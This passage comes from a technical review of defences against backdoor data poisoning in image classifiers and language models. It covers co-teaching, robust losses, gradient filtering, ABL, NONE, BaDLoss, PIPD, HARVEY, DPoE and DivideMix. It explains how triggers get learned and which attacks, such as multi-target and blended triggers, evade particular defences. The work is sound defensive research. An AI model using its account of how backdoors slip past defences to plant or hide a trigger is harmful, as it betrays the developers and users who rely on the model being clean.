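The exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. Suppose each network has memorised a random 10% of the scattered label errors. A network that selected its own examples would keep training on that 10%. With the exchange, it keeps training on an error it has memorised only if the other network has memorised it too, which is 1% of the errors if their mistakes are independent.

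A trigger removes this independence. Both networks train on the same 2,500 poisoned images, which all have the same square and label. In the linear calculation, the initial push on the trigger weight was 2,250 because the labels agreed, and a different random start hardly changes that. If both networks have learned that the square means "cat", the poisoned images have low loss in both, and each network passes them to the other.

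A batch of 128 images from the running example contains 6.4 poisoned images on average, and at a discard rate of 5% each network drops about six images. If both networks have already learned the trigger, the poisoned images have losses near 0.02, so the networks instead drop unpoisoned images, such as unusual trucks, blurred cats and any that annotators mislabelled by accident. This filtering raises the poisoned share of the training data from 5% to 5.2%.

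Some poisoned images remain even if neither network has learned the trigger and both give every poisoned image a higher loss than every clean one. The number of poisoned images varies between batches, but co-teaching drops only six images from each, so a batch with nine poisoned images keeps three. On average, 1.2 poisoned images remain per batch, or about 460 per epoch. Shen and Sanghavi's undefended networks learned a backdoor from 250. Dropping 13 images per batch would leave only about three poisoned images per epoch but would also remove roughly 2,600 clean ones. Ranking the whole dataset at once, as in iterative trimming, avoids this problem.

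Another weakness of co-teaching is that it starts discarding data gradually. If 10% of the images are poisoned, as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, and the defender estimates that rate correctly, co-teaching discards only 2% of the data, or 1,000 images, in the second epoch. At least 4,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images therefore remain in use. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, ordinary training had reduced the loss on BadNets-poisoned images almost to zero by the end of that epoch.

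Few studies, if any, have tested co-teaching directly on backdoored data. Abbasi and colleagues present it as a practical backdoor defence, but they cite the original 2018 paper, which tested it on label noise. Their recommendation therefore relies on an analogy between label noise and backdoor poisoning.

The closest experimental evidence is in Liu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks under Data Corruption* (2022). It tested self-paced learning, in which one network keeps the low-loss examples in each batch. Liu measured how often the model classified triggered test images correctly. With a patch trigger on 15% of CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images was 34.60% with self-paced learning and 2.10% with ordinary training. At a poisoning rate of 25%, accuracy with self-paced learning fell to 10.87%. A second network might improve these results, but the argument above gives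 little reason to expect a large gain.

### Two networks with different roles

Two networks can still help if they respond differently to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues attached a shallow shortcut to a deep network. The shortcut learns the trigger first, so the deep network is less likely to learn it. Their defence reduced the ASR to nearly zero in most of their tests. It still worked at a poisoning rate of 50%, because the shortcut learned the trigger sooner when more of the data was poisoned. When the trigger was weak, however, the shortcut also learned some easily learned clean features, and the deep network lost accuracy on ordinary images.

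In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) use a teacher and a student with the same architecture. They train the teacher normally on the poisoned data, so it contains the backdoor. Their method relies on the fact that a backdoored model usually still ranks the true class highly. In their BadNets example, the true class of a triggered image was among the teacher's top two predictions more than 80% of the time.

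The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every class except the recorded one. Suppose the teacher is given a triggered image of a truck labelled "cat" and outputs 0.98 for "cat", 0.012 for "truck" and 0.001 for each of the other eight classes. Removing "cat" and rescaling the rest gives 0.60 for "truck" and 0.05 for each of the others. The student therefore learns to give "truck" the highest probability, despite the false label.

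For a clean truck image, the same step removes the correct answer and leaves only the resemblance to other classes, such as cars and ships. The student is therefore less vulnerable to the trigger than the teacher, but worse on clean images. In the final stage, called mutual learning, the two train on a small clean set and learn from each other's predictions and internal features. The defender then uses the student.

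Mutual learning has little in common with co-teaching despite the similar name. Co-teaching networks have the same role, exchange selected examples, and need no clean data. In NT-ML, the networks exchange outputs after the defender has deliberately trained them differently, and the final stage requires trusted images. Huo and Wolter used clean sets as small as 1% of the training data, which would be 500 images for CIFAR-10. They report a lower ASR than five other defences across three datasets and six attacks, including clean-label attacks, which have no wrong labels for co-teaching to find.

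### Robust losses

A defender can also keep every example and change the loss function, so that examples with a high loss have less influence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, name generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy among the representative losses of this kind. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, generalised cross-entropy is

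$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy $-\ln p$, which has no upper limit. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1.

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term in which the prediction and the label swap places. That term contains the logarithm of the label, which is $\ln 0$ for every class except the recorded one, so implementations replace $\ln 0$ with a fixed number, often $-4$. The result is

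$$L_{\text{sym}} = -a \ln p + 4b\,(1 - p),$$

with weights $a$ and $b$ that the developer chooses.

The effect on training depends on how strongly each example pushes up the score of its recorded label. The push is $1-p$ for ordinary cross-entropy, $p^q(1-p)$ for the generalised version and $(1-p)(a + 4bp)$ for the symmetric one. With the common settings $q = 0.7$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the values are:

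| Training example | $p$ | Ordinary | Generalised | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image before training | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Typical truck, labelled "truck" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Unusual truck, labelled "truck" | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Triggered truck, labelled "cat", trigger not learned | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Triggered truck, labelled "cat", trigger learned | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

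Under ordinary cross-entropy, a mislabelled truck with $p = 0.02$ has about ten times as much influence on a training update as a typical truck. Under either robust loss it has less influence than the typical truck, which is why these losses slow the memorisation of scattered errors. They could also delay a backdoor if the network learns real trucks well before it learns the trigger.

Robust losses give no such protection at the start of training. Every image then has $p = 0.10$, so a robust loss shrinks every push by the same factor. In the linear calculation, consistent labels pushed 150 times as hard as random ones, and a robust loss doesn't change that ratio. If the network learns the trigger in the first epochs, the poisoned images may never have a high enough loss for the robust loss to suppress them.

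Once the network has learned the trigger, a poisoned image hardly pushes at all under any of the three losses, and nothing drives the network to give up the rule. The unusual truck loses most of its influence under generalised cross-entropy, so a correct example bears the cost. (Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy for another purpose, to separate suspect examples from the rest.)

Liu's thesis tested bootstrapping, which replaces each recorded label with a mixture of that label and the model's own prediction. This helps with ordinary label errors because the model often predicts the right class. But once the model has learned a trigger, it predicts the attacker's label for triggered images, so both parts of the mixture are that label. At a 15% poisoning rate with patch triggers, bootstrapping classified 2.09% of triggered images correctly, no better than ordinary training.

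### Filtering by gradient

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, discard examples according to their effect on the training update. For a model with one output, the gradient of example $i$ is $\alpha_i g_i$, where the number $\alpha_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and the vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A wrong label changes only $\alpha_i$, so it can lengthen, shrink or reverse the example's gradient but can't otherwise change its direction.

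In each batch, the method removes the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the largest $|\alpha_i|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the corruption rate. Any mislabeled example that remains can do only limited damage, because its gradient is no larger than those of the examples around it. The error in the average gradient is of order $\varepsilon$, whereas earlier guarantees for corruption of both inputs and labels were of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the data and the algorithm, as long as the attacker changes only labels.

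With several classes, the method ranks examples by the length of the vector $p - y$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. This ranking can differ from a ranking by loss. Suppose two images both have a probability of 0.2 for their recorded labels, and therefore the same loss, 1.61. If the model gives the remaining 0.8 to one other class, the length is 1.13. If it spreads the 0.8 evenly over nine classes, the length is 0.84. The filter removes an image that clearly looks like something else before one that is only hard to recognise, so it should keep more of the hard clean examples.

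The guarantee fails for triggered images because the trigger changes $g_i$ as well. All the poisoned images share a gradient direction that no clean image has, and their many small contributions add up. Once the network has learned the trigger, $p - y$ is close to zero for these images, so the filter keeps them.

### Adding bounded input changes

Liu's thesis tries to fix this by making the network insensitive to small changes in its input. If adding the trigger can't change the network's output, a truck image with the trigger looks to the network like any other truck image, and its label "cat" becomes an ordinary label error. A noisy-label method then has a realistic chance of finding it.

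The defender doesn't know the trigger, so Liu trains against the worst input change $c$ up to a size limit $\tau$:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{\|c\| \le \tau}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i + c),\, y_i\big).$$

This is a form of adversarial training, in which the developer deliberately perturbs the training inputs to make the model more robust. The labels $y_i$ in the formula should be the true ones, but the defender has only the poisoned ones. Liu therefore applies a noisy-label method at both steps. For each batch:

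1. Apply the noisy-label method to the original images, for example by setting aside those with a high loss.
2. Using the remaining images, compute one change $c$ that raises their loss, and limit each pixel's change to $\tau$.
3. Add $c$ to every image in the batch, apply the noisy-label method again, and update the network.

Any noisy-label method can fill steps 1 and 3, so Liu calls the procedure a meta-algorithm. Liu proved that if the network's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of input change, its expected loss on triggered inputs exceeds its perturbed training loss by at most $L(2\tau + \varepsilon\tau)$ plus the usual gap between training and test data. The $2\tau$ appears because the computed change and the real trigger can move the original image in opposite directions, each by up to $\tau$. The $\varepsilon\tau$ accounts for the share $\varepsilon$ of training images that carry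 the trigger. The bound uses training loss computed with the true labels, so it doesn't show that the noisy-label method will succeed.

Liu tested poisoning rates from 15% to 45%, with attacks that used several target classes at once. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 test images that the model assigned to their true class. Higher values are better, and the attack success rate (ASR) can't exceed 100% minus the value shown.

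| Training method | Patch, 15% | Patch, 35% | Blended, 15% | Blended, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.10% | 2.01% | 2.29% | 1.97% |
| Adversarial training alone | 66.64% | 60.19% | 65.15% | 47.84% |
| Self-paced learning | 34.60% | 11.74% | 11.60% | 12.71% |
| Self-paced learning + input changes | 77.60% | 15.40% | 74.77% | 50.79% |
| Gradient filtering | 81.71% | 31.27% | 6.41% | 9.42% |
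| Gradient filtering + input changes | 80.15% | 75.04% | 79.71% | 73.17% |
| Bootstrapping | 2.09% | 1.98% | 2.17% | 1.86% |
| Bootstrapping + input changes | 3.05% | 2.66% | 24.98% | 13.13% |

The unmodified methods mostly fail. The one clear exception was gradient filtering, which resisted the patch attack at 15% and classified triggered images about as well as clean ones (81.71% against 82.06%). At 25%, its accuracy on triggered images averaged 45.94%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so whether it worked depended largely on chance.

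Adding input changes made gradient filtering much more reliable. At 15% patch poison, the combination lowered clean accuracy by about five points, from 85.40% under ordinary training to 80.25%. Adversarial training alone lowered it to 66.77%. The other combinations were less reliable. Self-paced learning with input changes collapsed at higher rates of patch poison, and bootstrapping with input changes barely helped against patches on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same combination raised correct classification of patched images from 5.23% to 44.74% at the 15% rate.

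Liu also removed the noisy-label method from one step at a time. With 15% patch poison, gradient filtering gave 80.78% when used only in step 1 and 2.84% when used only in step 3. So computing the input changes from unfiltered data removed the protection that gradient filtering had provided by itself. A defender who adds adversarial training to a working filter, but computes the input changes from the unfiltered data, could end up with a backdoor that the filter alone would have stopped.

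Self-paced learning and gradient filtering discard a fixed share of each batch, so the defender has to estimate the poisoning rate. When Liu assumed a rate of 50% regardless of the true rate, gradient filtering with input changes still resisted patch poisoning at a true rate of 15%, but clean accuracy fell to 68.14%. At a true rate of 45%, the model correctly classified only 27.02% of patched images, compared with 58.90% in the main experiment.

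### Whether adversarial training helps or harms

The theory behind the meta-algorithm assumes that the trigger changes each pixel by less than $\tau$. Liu set $\tau$ to 0.05, or about 13/255 on the usual pixel scale. The patch trigger was a 3×3-pixel black-and-white checkerboard, which can change a pixel by almost the full range. The theory therefore does not cover the good results against patches.

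They are also hard to reconcile with the results of Gao, Wu and colleagues in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*. Their main test of a checkerboard patch used clean-label poison at a rate of 0.5%. As they raised the limit on pixel changes to 12/255, adversarial training strengthened the backdoor, and the ASR reached 100%. The ASR fell to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%. Liu's limit lies between these two values, yet with adversarial training alone, Liu's model assigned two-thirds of patched images to their true class.

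The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Liu used dirty-label poison, much higher poisoning rates and several target classes. The size limits also aren't equivalent, because Gao and colleagues computed a separate change for each image, whereas Liu averaged the preferred direction of change over the whole batch. The average is small when the preferred directions for a pixel differ between images. With 128 images and unrelated directions, the typical change would be about $0.05/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.004$, or 1/255. Neither study tested the other's procedure, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

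The two works agree on triggers that cover the whole image. Gao and colleagues found that a limit of 4/255 reduced the ASR of a blended attack almost to zero. At a similar clean accuracy of about 87%, random changes left an ASR of 30.96%, compared with less than 5% for adversarial changes.

To defend against patches, Gao and colleagues had to move pixels slightly instead of altering their values. This reduced the ASR of the clean-label patch attack to nearly zero, and clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Against dirty-label patches, a larger movement limit worked in most cases but failed at a poisoning rate of 10%. Moving pixels didn't remove the blended backdoor.

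The defender therefore has to choose a type of input change without knowing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that this choice also matters for poisons that aim to ruin accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Against one such poison, adversarial training that limited the change to each pixel gave 10.01% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, while limiting the total size of the change gave 77.2%. Both groups respond by mixing several types of change during training. Zhang and colleagues also select low-loss examples, but they tested the combination on perturbed images with label noise, not on backdoors.

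## Isolating the examples that are learned too quickly

Once a network has learned a trigger, the examples with the lowest loss are suspect. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) therefore proposed a defence, ABL, that reverses the small-loss rule. ABL lets the network learn the backdoor, collects the lowest-loss examples, and uses them to make the network forget the trigger. The defender doesn't need a trusted set or knowledge of the poisoning rate.

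### Holding back the clean examples

Under ordinary training, many clean images soon have losses as low as those of the poison. ABL stops the clean losses from falling that far. For the first 20 epochs it replaces the loss $\ell$ of each example with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

The sign is $+1$ when the loss is above $\gamma$ and $-1$ when it is below. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the recorded label a probability of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$.

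If the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.15 on an image of an unusual truck, the loss is 1.90. This is above $\gamma$, so the term is $+1.90$ and training reduces the loss. On a typical truck with a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.11 and the term becomes $-0.11$. Minimizing this negative term increases the loss, so the next update lowers the probability of "truck". The losses of clean images therefore tend to stay near $\gamma$.

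The same rule applies to a triggered truck labelled "cat", but *Anti-Backdoor Learning* says that poisoned examples escape the threshold because their loss drops so fast. The size of the gradient may explain this. The gradient on the recorded label's score has magnitude $1 - p$, which is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.02 when $p = 0.98$. A loss that falls gradually is therefore pushed back up strongly as soon as it crosses the threshold, while one that falls to 0.02 within a few updates is pushed up only about a twentieth as strongly.

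At a 10% BadNets poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the new loss raised the poisoned share of the 500 lowest-loss images from 26% to 100%. The share also reached 100% on the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 isolated poisoned images equally well, although training was less stable at 1.5.

### Unlearning from 1% of the data

A simpler defence would delete the low-loss examples after, say, five epochs and continue training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* found this ineffective. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss then, so the filter misses them, but after more epochs, more clean images also have a low loss. A poisoned example's loss becomes low only after the network has learned it, so whenever the filtering happens, the network used to filter the data already has the backdoor.

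ABL therefore isolates only the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains for another 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs it minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\hat D_c|}\sum_{i \in \hat D_c} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|\hat D_b|}\sum_{i \in \hat D_b} \ell_i,$$

where $\hat D_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat D_c$ is everything else. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated examples, which is called gradient ascent.

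The isolated set doesn't need to contain every poisoned example, because all the poisoned examples depend on the same link between trigger and target class. In the running example, isolating 500 of the 2,500 poisoned images leaves 2,000 among the other 49,500. Those 2,000 make up 4% of the first average, while the isolated ones make up all of the second. If the network is equally confident on both groups, the push to break the link is about 25 times as strong as the push to keep it.

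This advantage shrinks to about 2 to 1 when half the data is poisoned, and to 1.4 to 1 at a poisoning rate of 70%. ABL's stress tests show the same trend for the blended attack. With 1% of the training data isolated, its ASR rose from 27.28% at a poisoning rate of 50% to 62.28% at 70%. The ASR of BadNets stayed at about 5% at both rates.

The weighting also increases the harm from isolating a clean image by mistake. Such an image teaches the network to reject a correct label, and it counts 99 times as much as any image outside the isolated set. In ABL's tests, isolating more images lowered the ASR but also reduced clean accuracy.

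### Results against ten attacks

The main test used CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-16-1, the narrow 16-layer network used for the loss curves described earlier. Across ten attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, ABL cut the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%, while average clean accuracy rose from 83.55% to 84.76%. On an unpoisoned dataset, ABL reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The blended attack (16.23%), Dynamic (18.46%) and CBA (29.81%) kept a substantial ASR after ABL. Learning speed doesn't explain these exceptions. SIG, FC and LBA had the slowest-falling losses, yet ABL reduced their ASRs to below 0.1%. ABL only partly removed the blended and Dynamic attacks, even though their losses were near zero after two epochs.

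*Anti-Backdoor Learning* suggests that the blended trigger may be hard to isolate and unlearn because it mixes with the background and resembles natural variation. It suggests the same about SIG, whose stripes also cover the whole image, but this doesn't fit SIG's ASR of 0.09% on CIFAR-10. In Dynamic and CBA, the trigger varies from image to image, so unlearning it on 500 images may carry over less well to the rest.

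### What to do with the isolated examples

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* compared gradient ascent with ten other ways of treating the isolated examples, against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%. It isolated 1% of the data for gradient ascent but 20% for the alternatives, because most of them fail with 1%.

| Treatment | Share isolated | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 85.43% |
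| Give isolated images random classes | 20% | 75.12% | 83.47% |
| Shuffle their labels | 20% | 30.23% | 83.76% |
| Relabel them with a new model (self-learning) | 20% | 21.26% | 84.38% |
| Discard them and fine-tune all layers | 20% | 99.12% | 83.64% |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 20% | 11.21% | 86.02% |
| Gradient ascent (ABL) | 1% | 3.04% | 86.11% |

Discarding the poisoned images and continuing to train the same network barely helped. Ordinary training on clean images does little to remove a backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger. Retraining from random weights worked far better, even though discarding an isolated set of 10,000 images also removes at least 5,000 clean ones. The remaining attack success rate of 11.21% suggests that some poisoned images were not isolated.

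Self-learning trains a model on the other 80% of the data, uses it to pseudo-label the isolated images, and then trains on all the data. It can relabel a truck image that carries the trigger as "truck", but only if the relabelling model has no backdoor. That condition fails when the isolated set is small. With 1% isolated, about 4,500 poisoned images stayed in the training data, and the attack success rate was at least 99.9% under every treatment except gradient ascent.

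### Triggers that the network doesn't learn first

ABL depends on the network learning the backdoor before it learns the real classes. Wang, Ding and colleagues argued in *Training with More Confidence* (2022) that this assumption is unreliable. They tested attacks in which the target class depends on the image's true class. The network must then recognise a truck before it can give the wrong answer for trucks, so it can't learn the backdoor much earlier than the real classes.

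Their own defence, NONE, uses neuron activations rather than loss. It looks for neurons that are active on almost every input, because their analysis links backdoors to parts of a network that behave linearly. It then removes training images with unusual activations in those neurons, resets the neurons and continues training. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Network | No defence | ABL | NONE |
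|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | ResNet-18 | 100% | 1.66% | 1.07% |
| One target class | VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 4.91% |
| One target class | NiN | 100% | 100% | 2.32% |
| Target depends on true class | ResNet-18 | 92.00% | 83.48% | 1.04% |
| Target depends on true class | VGG16 | 96.86% | 86.91% | 1.22% |
| Target depends on true class | NiN | 78.56% | 77.69% | 1.27% |

The ResNet-18 rows support the objection. The same defence that removed a single-target backdoor hardly affected one with several targets. The gap was even larger on traffic signs, where the ASR was 0.93% with one target and 93.93% with several. In the other rows, ABL also failed against plain BadNets on two older network designs, VGG16 and NiN, possibly because they learn the trigger more slowly. NONE is weak against large triggers. On images of 32×32 pixels, the ASR under NONE rose to 32.27% for a 15×15-pixel patch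 and 99.82% for a 20×20 patch.

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) confirms the problem with multiple targets. It tested attacks that used one trigger with several target classes on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. At a poisoning rate of 0.6%, ABL left an average ASR of 68.5% with two target classes and 44.1% with ten. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, ABL held the two-target attack's ASR to 3.6%, but that ASR was below 72% even without a defence.

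ABL can also fail against attacks with a single target. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* repeated the original setting, CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-16-1, and obtained an average ASR of 5.54% over six attacks, close to the published result. But with ResNet-18, the warping attack WaNet still had an ASR of 55.81%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the blended attack had an ASR of 99.99%, while the other five attacks fell below 2%. ABL also lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points with ResNet-18 and 10 points on Tiny-ImageNet, more than the original paper suggests. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that ABL reduced the blended attack's ASR to 1.42% but left SIG's at 97.61%.

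According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), models typically learn poisoned examples early when the trigger is large and the poisoning rate is high, but not when the attack is weak. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found no consistent evidence that classifiers built on pre-trained encoders learn backdoors faster than clean data. These encoders are networks that have already learned to extract general features. In one setting, ABL isolated clean examples instead of poisoned ones. A likely reason is that the encoder already recognises the real objects, so the classifier can learn the clean task quickly.

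### Comparing whole loss trajectories

If some triggers are learned faster than clean data and others more slowly, a defender could look for any unusual pattern of learning. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, built a defence called BaDLoss on this idea. It needs 250 trusted examples and works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data for 30 epochs, and record the loss of every example after each epoch. Each example then has a trajectory, a list of up to 30 numbers.
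2. For each example, find the 50 trusted trajectories closest to its own and average the distances to them.
3. Discard the 40% of examples with the largest average distance, and retrain from scratch.

A made-up case with three epochs shows the difference from a loss threshold. Let a trusted image have losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6. A quickly learned poison with losses of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01 lies at a distance of

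$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.15^2 + 0.59^2} \approx 1.98.$$

A slowly learned poison with losses of 2.3, 2.6 and 2.4 is 2.30 from the trusted image, while an ordinary clean image with losses of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.7 is only 0.24 away. Ranking by final loss would put the two poisons at opposite ends, but both are far from the trusted image.

Alex and colleagues tested seven attacks at once. The attacks used different triggers and target classes, and together they poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10. An undefended ResNet-50 learned them all to some degree, with an average ASR of 81.12%. ABL lowered the average to 63.87%, and BaDLoss lowered it to 7.98%.

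This comparison used a modified version of ABL. Unlearning was unstable in their experiments, so they instead removed the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained. When they ran the same attacks one at a time, the average ASR after this version of ABL was even higher, at 81.34%, so the comparison doesn't show that combining attacks defeated ABL. Low poisoning rates could be responsible, since each attack altered at most 3% of the data. But *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reported an ASR of only 3.01% for BadNets at a rate of 1%, so replacing unlearning or changing the network or optimiser probably mattered as well.

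In this work, a blended random-noise trigger was harder to learn than ordinary images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one, so the order of learning reversed within a single type of attack. This is the most direct evidence so far that the poisoning rate can explain at least part of the disagreement between *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and Shen and Sanghavi, who saw networks fit clean data first.

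It also shows that BaDLoss struggles when the model learns poisoned examples at the same pace as clean ones, a limit Alex and colleagues acknowledge. In the seven-attack test, the clean-label stripe attack still had an ASR of 33.52%. On traffic signs, a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies still had an ASR of 49.32%.

Discarding 40% of CIFAR-10 removes 20,000 images, of which only about 4,000 can be poisoned, so most of the discarded images are clean. Clean accuracy fell from 91.76% to 88.43%. Rare classes may be affected most, because their trajectories are less stable and so look more anomalous.

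### Refining the isolated set

Another response is to use ABL's early loss signal only to find a few starting examples. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) introduces PIPD, which trains with ABL's threshold loss, then treats the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. After that, PIPD relies on the network's internal features.

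A layer of an image network contains many channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern. For channel $i$, let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of its response over the probably clean images. PIPD computes

$$d_i = \max_{x \in \text{probable poison}} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the channel's response to image $x$. A large value means that at least one suspected image excites the channel far more than clean images normally do. PIPD picks the channels with the largest values in each layer, adds up their responses for every training image, and splits the totals into a high group and a low group. The images in the low group join the probably clean set, which gives better estimates of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the next round.

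The extra rounds greatly reduce the ASR. In one test, the ASR of BadNets was 99.81% after one round and 0.54% after two. The ASR of the blended attack took three rounds to fall from 98.73% to 0.72%. Even when 80% of the "probable poison" was actually clean, the method found at least 99.7% of the poisoned images in all five attacks tested, presumably because taking the maximum works with only a few images that are actually poisoned.

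Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PIPD caught an average of 99.95% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. ABL's loss alone caught 90.64% and wrongly flagged 1.07%. At these rates, PIPD would miss about one poisoned image in the running example, and ABL would miss about 234.

Chen and colleagues also changed the unlearning step. They apply gradient ascent to an isolated image only while the network still predicts its recorded label, so the ascent on a triggered truck labeled "cat" stops once the network no longer predicts "cat". Across nine attacks on ResNet-18, the final ASR averaged 0.43% and clean accuracy 94.50%, against 2.70% and 89.41% for ABL. NONE, which had clearly beaten ABL in its own tests, had an average ASR of 41.11%. Its ASR against the blended attack was 99.57%, which is consistent with its known weakness against large triggers.

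PIPD still depends on the first ranking by loss. If the network learns a trigger slowly, poisoned images could enter the "probably clean" set and raise the averages used to detect them. Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 suggest that PIPD is nevertheless more robust than ABL, as it reduced SIG to 10.92%.

The defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, called HARVEY, refines the isolated set by making the scoring model worse at everything except the backdoor. It trains a new model on the half of the data with the lowest loss and uses gradient ascent to make that model forget the other half. It then splits the data again and repeats. An example counts as poisoned if the second term of its symmetric cross-entropy, $C(1-p)$, is below $C/2$, that is, if the model gives the recorded label a probability $p$ above one half. Ordinary cross-entropy would rank the examples in the same order, so the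 benefit of using this term is its natural cut-off.

After several rounds, the model also accepts most clean images of the target class. HARVEY therefore rechecks the suspects with the model from the first round, puts those that look clean back in the training set, and trains the final classifier without the rest. Against a blended attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images along with roughly 2,200 clean ones. The attack success rate was 0.58%, and clean accuracy was 93.37%, compared with 94.01% without a defence.

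### A shallow model for text

In text, a trigger may be a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, use a shallow model to absorb such triggers, much as Zhu and colleagues do for images. Their method, DPoE (denoised product of experts), trains the first few layers of a language model alongside the full model. If $b$ and $p$ are the class probabilities from the shallow and full models, the combined prediction is

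$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\ln p + \beta \ln b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the shallow model. Training uses the loss of $\hat p$, but the defender deploys only the full model.

Suppose that in a two-class task with $\beta = 1$, the full model gives each class a probability of 0.5. If the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives the attacker's label 0.98, the combined probability is also 0.98. The loss gradient with respect to the full model's logit for that label then has a magnitude of only $1 - 0.98 = 0.02$, so the full model learns almost nothing from this example. On a clean text where the shallow model also gives each class 0.5, the magnitude is 0.5, and the full model learns normally.

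The poisoned texts still have the wrong labels, so Liu and colleagues added a method from noisy-label learning. They compared four: label smoothing, symmetric cross-entropy, giving less weight to examples on which the shallow model is confident, and R-Drop, which trains the model to give consistent predictions when parts of it are randomly switched off. They tested these on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics, with each type of trigger alone and with all three types mixed.

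On film reviews with mixed triggers, the ASR was 96.84% without a defence, 28.35% with the two-model combination alone, and 12.65% with R-Drop added. Even a model trained on clean data had an ASR of 20.61%, because inserting a trigger changes the meaning of some reviews. R-Drop also recovered clean accuracy lost to the combination, raising it from 89.76% to 94.87% on news topics with rare-word triggers.

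No single noisy-label method was best in every test, and symmetric cross-entropy left a higher ASR than the two-model combination alone in nine of the twelve. With R-Drop, DPoE also worked on Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model, where the ASR on film reviews ranged from 7.32% to 19.54%. But all the mixed triggers shared one target class, so these tests don't cover the attacks with several target classes that defeated ABL.

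## Ignoring suspect labels but keeping the inputs

A filter that discards suspect examples also discards their images, most of which were clean in the case of BaDLoss. An image of an unusual truck is worth keeping even if the defender distrusts its label, and a triggered truck labelled "cat" is still a photograph of a truck. Semi-supervised learning can use both images because it trains on some examples with labels and on others without, and the model supplies pseudo-labels for the second group. A defender can therefore put trusted examples in a clean pool and the rest in a suspect pool, and ignore the suspect pool's labels during training.

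### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, applied this idea to ordinary label noise. Like co-teaching, their method trains two networks:

1. Train both networks on all the recorded labels for a short warm-up (10 epochs on CIFAR-10).
2. Compute every example's loss under each network, and fit a mixture of two normal distributions to each set of losses.
3. For each example, calculate the probability $w$ that it belongs to the distribution with the lower mean. Put it in the clean pool if $w$ is at least 0.5 and in the suspect pool otherwise.
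4. Train each network on the pools computed from the other network's losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in every epoch.

If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of examples in the two distributions, with means $\mu_1 < \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then an example with loss $\ell$ has

$$w = \frac{\pi_1 N(\ell;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1)}{\pi_1 N(\ell;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1) + \pi_2 N(\ell;\, \mu_2, \sigma_2)},$$

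where $N$ is the normal density. The fit estimates how many examples belong to each group, so the defender doesn't have to guess the noise rate, as co-teaching requires.

Because labels in the clean pool may still be wrong, DivideMix replaces each label $y$ there with $w y + (1-w) p$, where $p$ is the network's prediction averaged over several altered copies of the image. In the suspect pool, it replaces each label with the average of both networks' predictions. It then sharpens all these labels by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

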